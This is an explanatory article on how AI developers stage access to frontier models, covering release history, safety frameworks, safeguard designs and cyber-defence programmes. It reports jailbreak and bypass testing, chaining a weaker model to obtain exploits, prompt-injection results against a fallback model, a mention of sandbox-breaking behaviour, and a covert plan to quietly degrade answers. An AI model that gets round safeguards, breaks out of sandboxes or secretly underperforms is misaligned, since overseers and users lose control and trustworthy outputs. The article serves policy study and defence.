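# Staged access to frontier AI models for outside developers and autonomous agents

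## What staged access is and how the practice began

Staged access means releasing an AI model's capabilities in steps, by time, user or capability, instead of all at once. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series, which write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry, and operate computers. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital's engineers fix it or help a thief exploit it, and the model's developer often cannot tell from the request which one is asking. Developers stage access to try to give the engineers the model first, or with fewer restrictions, and to learn from how they use it before giving more people access.

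Access to everyday products is staged in the same ways. A phone maker stages by time when it sends a software update to a small share of handsets and waits for complaints before sending it to the rest. A pharmacist stages by user when selling a strong painkiller only to people with a prescription. Parents stage by capability when they let a child play on a games console but lock its shop, which they can still use themselves. AI developers combine these methods freely. For example, a developer can first give a few testers the full model, then release the same model to the public with some functions turned off.

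### Five things a developer can vary

The simplest choice is which model a customer gets. Developers sell several models of different strength, and a customer may get the weaker ones but not the strongest. People use a model through a website or app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests to the developer's computers and receive the model's outputs. Either way, the customer never holds the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Everything else on the list depends on this, because the developer can monitor an API account and close it, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model unobserved and retrain it to drop its restrictions.

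Two customers who use the same model can have different safeguards. One kind of safeguard is a classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests or outputs and blocks or flags risky ones. The developer can turn a classifier off for one account and leave it on for another. Another kind is a trained refusal, where the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Trained refusals are harder to remove for a single customer, so a developer may train a second version of the model that refuses less in one field and offer it only to approved users.

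Tools and permissions matter most for agents. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a terminal or another company's service. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a user who wants Codex, the company's programming agent, to sort photographs. The user can let the agent's commands read and change files in the pictures folder while blocking the network, so that the commands cannot upload anything. The user sets these limits using controls and default settings that the developer provides.

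A developer can also ration use, often for commercial reasons. According to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic left its Fable 5.1 model out of the free plan, charged subscribers on the $20 plan separately for each message, and let those on more expensive plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Capping requests also makes it harder to train a copycat model on the original's outputs.

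The last setting is how closely the developer monitors use. Under data retention, the developer keeps customers' requests and outputs for some period so that staff or automated systems can search them for misuse. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no such record, which protects customers' secrets but also removes material for a later investigation. Developers often trade one setting against another. Claude Mythos, for example, is Anthropic's model with some safeguards lifted for vetted organisations. *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), from the consumer blog Quick Online Tips, reports that the model comes with 30 days of retention by default and that a further set of enterprise safeguards can make it compatible with zero retention.

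### Capability levels and the safeguards they require

How tight the settings need to be depends on what the model can do, and the larger developers have published rules linking the two. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' documents. They looked for an if-then rule: if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the company must have safeguards of a stated strength in place, or pause if it cannot provide them.

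OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to improve AI. Both levels refer to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

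OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misuse in place before it gives outsiders access to a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. To classify a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

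OpenAI lists three kinds of argument that can show a model to be safe enough from malicious users: the model refuses harmful tasks even under pressure, monitoring catches abusers before they do much damage, or the people with access will not misuse it. OpenAI calls the last argument trust-based access. It links staged access to a safety framework by treating the choice of users as a safeguard, which can replace refusals that would get in a defender's way.

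Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in preparation. The company paused only those Astra activities that did not meet new, stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was less than a full halt, although OpenAI called the finding preliminary and had not yet classified the model. Later that month, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

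Outsiders can hold companies to these documents only to a limited degree. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Wording such as "may consider" often left the company free to decide at the time what to do. The scores measure what the companies wrote, and a company may do better or worse in practice. The documents now have some legal weight. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

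Staging begins before any customer is involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from sealed-off research to use by the company's own staff, and another before it goes to outsiders. OpenAI says it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra under this process.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged access in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. It released four versions of increasing size, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the first (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI feared that people would use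 the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Because larger models tended to write better, OpenAI used size as a proxy for danger, and what it learned from each version helped it decide on the next.

OpenAI also staged access by user to some extent, working with four outside research groups under legal agreements or through a secure interface to the larger models. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff monitored public forums and found talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse. They conceded that they could not see what states or well-funded criminal groups were doing, so the lack of observed misuse is weak evidence. It also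 doesn't show whether the delay worked or the danger was small to begin with.

OpenAI also could not keep sole control over the release of such a model for long. During those months a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. The delay could still provide time, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, describes the aim as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, because testers who owe their access to the developer may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

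OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the weights private and let people use the model through an API and a web page, after waiting for approval. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a text, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor what customers did and cut off their access. Shevlane (2022) acknowledges in *Structured Access* that commercial motives also played a part.

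Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this arrangement structured access and set out the theory behind it. Structured access controls how users interact with a model, to stop them from doing harm with it or from modifying or copying it to escape the controls. He argues that a model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that they can use. A developer cannot permit only the good uses by withholding some of the information. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users either couldn't use it at all or found substitute code online and could use it however they liked. Published information also spreads and cannot be recalled. Letting people use the model without giving them the file avoids these problems, because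 the developer can set rules for each user, check whether they follow them, and revise its decisions later.

By this standard, Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access. Anyone who downloaded a version could retrain it, and the small versions were worse at every task, including harmless ones. The criticism seems right, and it explains why later developers keep the model on their own computers and stage access to it.

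Shevlane also raised the objection that the method lets a company with a commercial interest decide who may use what. He replied that publishing the weights lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. This is an argument against the view that open publication would spread that power more widely, but it does not justify leaving the power with the company.

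*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options for releasing a model on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, access through a page the developer hosts, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. In the paper, "staged release" means release in stages over time, a narrower sense than the one now common. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that large companies had moved towards the closed end after GPT-2. It also shows a risk of stages that end in a download. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

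A system's place on that scale does not settle who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, meaning whether a part of a system is available, from access, meaning whether people have the money, skill and suitable software to use it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is free to download, but running it takes at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in all. A simple chat page, by contrast, lets people with no technical training use a closed model, including those who would use it to cause harm. Under staged access, price, quotas and ease of use therefore also help determine how far a capability spreads, regardless of whom the developer approves.

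### What had changed by 2026

Under the GPT-2 schedule, OpenAI held back a larger model while the public used a smaller one. In December 2025 it signalled a different approach for cybersecurity. In a Bloomberg note titled *OpenAI* (2025), Coulton reported that the company would plan as though each new model might reach the High level and would use layered safeguards. SC Media reported that OpenAI planned to offer qualifying cyber defence customers tiered access to enhanced capabilities.

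Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of 9 June, presents a single underlying model under two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 went on general release. When a request touches certain risky topics, such as parts of cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted those safeguards in some areas and limited access to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, its programme for such partners. A security engineer in the programme and one outside it could therefore put the same question to the same underlying model and get answers of different quality because their accounts have different access.

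The user, too, is now often a program. GPT-3's customers already called the model from their own software, but that software mostly passed on what a person had typed, whereas an agent decides what to request next. Evidence of this change is easier to find in the companies' products than in user counts. OpenAI has published guidance on running persistent agents, which have their own identity and work under automatic review. Anthropic's planned monitoring for business customers covers misuse by AI agents as well as by people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*. To get approval to use GPT-3, customers had to say who they were and what they meant to do. A customer running an agent may answer both questions honestly without knowing what the agent will do an hour later.

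## Choosing what to hold back and in what form to release the rest

A developer that stages access to a model has to first find out what the model can do, then decide whether any of those capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict, and then choose how to release the rest. The last choice involves the most trade-offs, because every option denies something to people who would have used it well.

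### Testing the model against a threshold

In a test for dangerous capability, the developer gives the model a task that would help an attacker and counts how often it succeeds. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.2 to find 1,829 already published software flaws. It found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI also tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run an attacker's code. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its security model GPT-5.6-Cyber, describes these tests.

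In biology, developers rely more on stand-ins for the real task. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. It had not trained them for this, but its Mythos-class models beat software built for work on proteins. Developers therefore have to test for skills they did not deliberately train.

Anthropic also gave people research problems to work on with Mythos 5.2, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants on that problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, its published account of the model's tests, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

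Comparing mixed results like these with a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model, and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High in cybersecurity but not Critical. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complains that it is unclear what score would have met it. The complaint seems fair, because unless a company sets the score beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the threshold after seeing the result.

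Even a clear threshold leaves the form of release open, and OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to similar cyber capabilities in different ways.

### Withholding the whole model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and suppliers of critical software, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. Less than three months later, it released a Mythos-class model to the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

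Withholding a model is hard to get around because the public has no accounts to misuse, but it also blocks harmless uses. Most of what people do with a general model has nothing to do with hacking or viruses, so few sessions with Fable 5 triggered its safeguards. Waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have kept the model from all its users for weeks or months longer, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer that waits also can't learn from ordinary traffic where its safeguards go wrong.

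A developer can also withhold a single ability by limiting it in training. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company says the models perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that the limits did not make them worse at programming. No customer can misuse an ability the model lacks, but approved users lose it too. The method would suit cybersecurity poorly, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

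### One model under two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers block requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as requests that look like distillation (training a copycat model on another model's outputs). In Mythos, Anthropic removes the safeguards that would hinder work in the customer's field. For example, it planned to give approved biologists the model with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. By November, organisations in either field could apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

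Using classifiers lets Anthropic change what it holds back without retraining the model. It retrained Fable 5's classifiers twice within two months of launch, once to close a gap and once to let more biology questions through.

The public version still has the full capability behind its safeguards, so a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past them, could give users access to it. Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours testing it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both models over a narrower bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone until the end of June.

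Later tests also showed that safeguards on one model do not control what a person can do with several. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that testers from Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests over 74 hours but could not make Fable 5.1 produce a working exploit by itself. They got four exploits by bringing in a second, weaker model.

The two versions share their weights, so a difference between their scores can show how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened, although paddo notes that none of the tasks were about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the gap. Anthropic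 also says it ran the test with earlier, less precise safeguards, so customers may see a smaller reduction than the gap suggests.

### Training a separate permissive model

OpenAI's verified-access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model still refuses many of them because of its training. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, and offers it for authorised work such as checking whether a flaw is exploitable.

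The August announcement compares four combinations of model and access. The last column of the table gives the outcome of a single request for a tool that bypasses the protection on a Mac's stored passwords and reads a browser's saved data.

| Model and access | Advanced security requests completed | Outcome of the Mac request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% | Refused |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | Refused |
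| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% | Refused |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | Answered |

The percentages come from OpenAI's own test, which counts how often a model responds to requests for techniques such as getting past a login or gaining greater control of a machine. A model could score 95% with answers that don't work. OpenAI chose requests of the kind that models usually refuse, so the figures don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 98% of all security work. Daybreak Blue adds only half a percentage point on this test, but OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for other tasks, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. A thief who took over an approved account could also expect a response rate of roughly 95%, so preventing misuse depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks its users and protects their accounts.

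An earlier comparison, in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), follows one job through three levels of access. A user asks for a program that exploits a published flaw, which a defender might use to test a fix. Under standard safeguards, OpenAI's system flags the request, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected software. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a practice server to run it on. The user then asks for an attack on a live machine. GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack program and reports that it has used it to break into a local test service. The request includes no proof that the user may attack the named target, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring to keep such attacks within authorised scope.

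OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to also be more skilled, particularly at finding unknown flaws and combining exploits. Daybreak Red customers therefore get some capability that other customers lack, as well as fewer refusals.

A separate model is another product to train and test, and it can perform worse on some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a difficult exploit-writing test under the standard limit of 300 turns. OpenAI launched the permissive model before publishing its system card, which it promised for later, so early customers may have had less evidence about its risks than they wanted.

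### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic combines its two sets of safeguards with another form of release, in which a weaker model answers requests that the stronger one is not allowed to answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers if the request concerns cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology. Someone whose harmless question triggers the classifier therefore still gets a competent answer. This approach works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic says that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help in biology as Fable can.

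However, the weaker model can be easier to attack. The system card for Fable 5.1, which paddo quotes, covers attacks on agents such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one of these tests, a weaker model handled 64% of the requests. All the successful attacks were on that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 responses from Fable itself. The comparison somewhat overstates Fable's resistance, because the classifiers send the most suspicious requests to the weaker model and Fable gets an easier mix. But Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with this arrangement behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

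Customers also need to know when the switch happens. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic planned to make answers worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust their tests of the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic replaced the plan with a visible handover to Opus 4.8.

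In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and block very few harmless requests. Anthropic conceded that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong trade-off. Its critics had the better argument, because a customer who doesn't know that an answer is worse may rely on it.

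### The cost of false blocks

Any classifier that catches most harmful requests will also block some harmless ones, and harmless requests are far more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so even with this accuracy, about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

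Anthropic deliberately adds to this number by setting its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls this a safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier release, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At first, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, and Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more routine programming.

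Anthropic has since reduced the margin. In August 2026 it reported about 85% fewer handovers to a weaker model on biology questions. It reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, made about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. It said the safeguards were as robust as before. These figures come from the company's own early testing and don't measure what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

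Safeguards also affect some users much more than the average suggests. Anthropic said that its safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions, but that figure covered everyone who used Fable 5, most of whom had no reason to ask about viruses or exploits. For a drug researcher, the share could be close to 100%. Even after the August changes, Fable passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

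### Whether capability alone can set the tier

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a principle of proportionate access for deciding how tightly to restrict a system. The more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have it and the more conditions they should meet, although a system shown to be safe can be opened more widely. They describe three tiers. Anyone may use the deliberately limited models in the learning tier, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses use the exploration tier, where identity checks tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations may use the frontier tier, and the provider records what they do.

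To place a system, an assessor gives it a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest result decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model of middling capability that drafts invoices for a clerk to check might score 2 for capability and no more than 2 on anything else, which puts it in the exploration tier. If the company lets the same model run for weeks and pay the invoices itself, its autonomy score rises to 3 and it moves to the frontier tier, even though its capability hasn't changed. Under this rule, capability sets the lowest tier a system can have, and the other measures can only raise it.

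Fable and Mythos are a harder case because they have identical weights but very different access. Toh and Jain hold that a harmless purpose cannot put a model in a lower tier than its capabilities require. If the assessor tests Fable with its safeguards off, it belongs in the frontier tier and the public should not have it, but with them on it might qualify for a lower tier. The paper does not settle which version to test. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, it makes sense to test both. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can do, and testing with them off shows how much harm a successful jailbreak could cause.

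Taking the maximum also ignores how risks add up. A system that scores 2 on all four measures gets the same tier as one that scores 2 on a single measure and 1 on the rest. Toh and Jain offer their scheme as a framework for regulators and have not tried it on real systems. They acknowledge that restricting the strongest models concentrates capability in fewer hands.

### When others already have the capability

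Holding an ability back achieves little if attackers can get it elsewhere. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, it found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if it is right, blocking those particular requests withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get from other models.

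The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Once a downloadable model reaches a given level of skill, other companies' refusals at that level offer very little protection. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish regardless of the rules, and claim only that restricted access makes the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

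The decision should then depend on how much a model adds to what people can already get. Anthropic has proposed judging jailbreaks partly by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, and releases can be judged the same way. Mythos 5.2 seems to add something real but limited. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs the model found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. Someone with unrestricted access to all those other models could have found the rest.

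A general release can help competitors catch up, because they can train on the model's outputs. Anthropic says that such copying happens on an industrial scale and that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If that holds in practice, a developer can release a model to the public and lose less of its lead.

The value of a few months' lead depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, however capable their model is. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. He also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. A new model can therefore find flaws that earlier models missed, so defenders need a new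 head start with each release.

Repairs can also take longer than discovery. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a machine, all in the core of one widely used operating system. When it announced this, it was still working with others to disclose and fix them. Suppose defenders get a model three months before attackers have anything as good, and a flaw takes a month to fix. A browser that updates itself within days will get the fix in time, but a hospital scanner that gets new software once a year may still have the flaw when attackers catch up.

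## Running a limited first release

After choosing the form of a release, a developer has to decide how many people get access at first. A model with a dangerous capability is usually released in four steps, which can overlap. Outside evaluators test the model, a small group of partners uses it in real work, a larger group joins them, and then anyone who meets published conditions can apply.

### From evaluators to open applications

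Developers bring in outside evaluators to check their own assessment of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The evaluators use the model before the public does and can often publish their findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. XBOW, a company that tests software security, found the model a significant step up from existing models at attacking websites. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, cites both results. It also cites two new academic benchmarks on which the model came first, but these are less independent because Anthropic supported their development.

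In June 2026, the US president signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before public release, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

A small group of partners can show how many flaws a model will find in a bank's own software, for example, and whether the bank's staff can keep up with the repairs. Evaluators can't show this because they mostly work on practice targets. Partners can also report which safeguards interfere with their work. In exchange, they get the model before their competitors, often with free use and technical help. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the security industry. The developer normally picks the partners, although the US government helped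 approve customers for GPT-5.6.

A larger group lets the developer find out whether the first results hold in other industries and whether its staff can vet and support more participants. New participants can use methods from the first round as well as the model. Anthropic, for example, offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help its first partners find flaws faster.

Open applications bring in people the developer did not invite. From them, the developer learns how well its checks screen strangers and which legitimate users it had overlooked. Successful applicants get access suited to their work, often with more restrictions than the first partners had.

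### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, bringing the total to about 50. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

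Anthropic restricted access because the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution was justified.

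Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the partners. After the trial period, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, asked partners to share what they learned with each other where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. The credits probably affect the results, because a partner that pays nothing can scan all its code repeatedly, while a later customer may scan only the parts it worries about most.

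By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model had a lower false alarm rate than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

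Anthropic also learned from the pilot that finding flaws had become easy and that the slow part was now checking them, reporting them and writing fixes. Tests on practice targets could not have shown this. Some maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In response, Anthropic planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

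Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. All of them met the criterion given in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

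This criterion makes sense for a head start, because one repair in a widely used product protects everyone who installs it. It also favours large suppliers. A small hospital would not qualify and has to rely on its software suppliers being in the programme.

Anthropic did not name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. CyberScoop's sources named two companies, Netskope and Rubrik.

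Each newcomer had to meet security requirements before getting access, but the June announcement did not list them. A later help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), gives some idea of what Anthropic asks for. It covers the tier that Glasswing members joined in October. Applicants must attest that they have phishing-resistant logins, staff background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic, and they can have at most 25 approved users. Existing members did not need fresh approval for models they already used, so the first partners may have met a different standard.

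In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan their code without direct access to the model. Each customer received a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk, because a customer who receives only a list cannot steer the model towards an attack.

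On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams fewer restrictions on Anthropic's less capable models. The combined programme takes applications and has three tiers. Glasswing members moved to the least restricted tier.

### What the partners found and how much they fixed

Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. Across both groups, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical.

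The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of members. CNA reports that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. But if the most active users were the most likely to answer, the partners missing from the survey may have found far less. Anthropic also has not published how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed, which matters more to the value of their head start than how many they found.

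Repair figures do exist for the open-source scans. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that covers findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (3,225 of them without that review) | 5,087 |
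| Known to have a released fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The model also tended to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them.

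Critics outside Anthropic count even fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, analysed the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. After he removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained, and the ledger marked only 217 of those as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's count of 629 may be higher partly because it tries to include fixes that maintainers release without publishing a notice.

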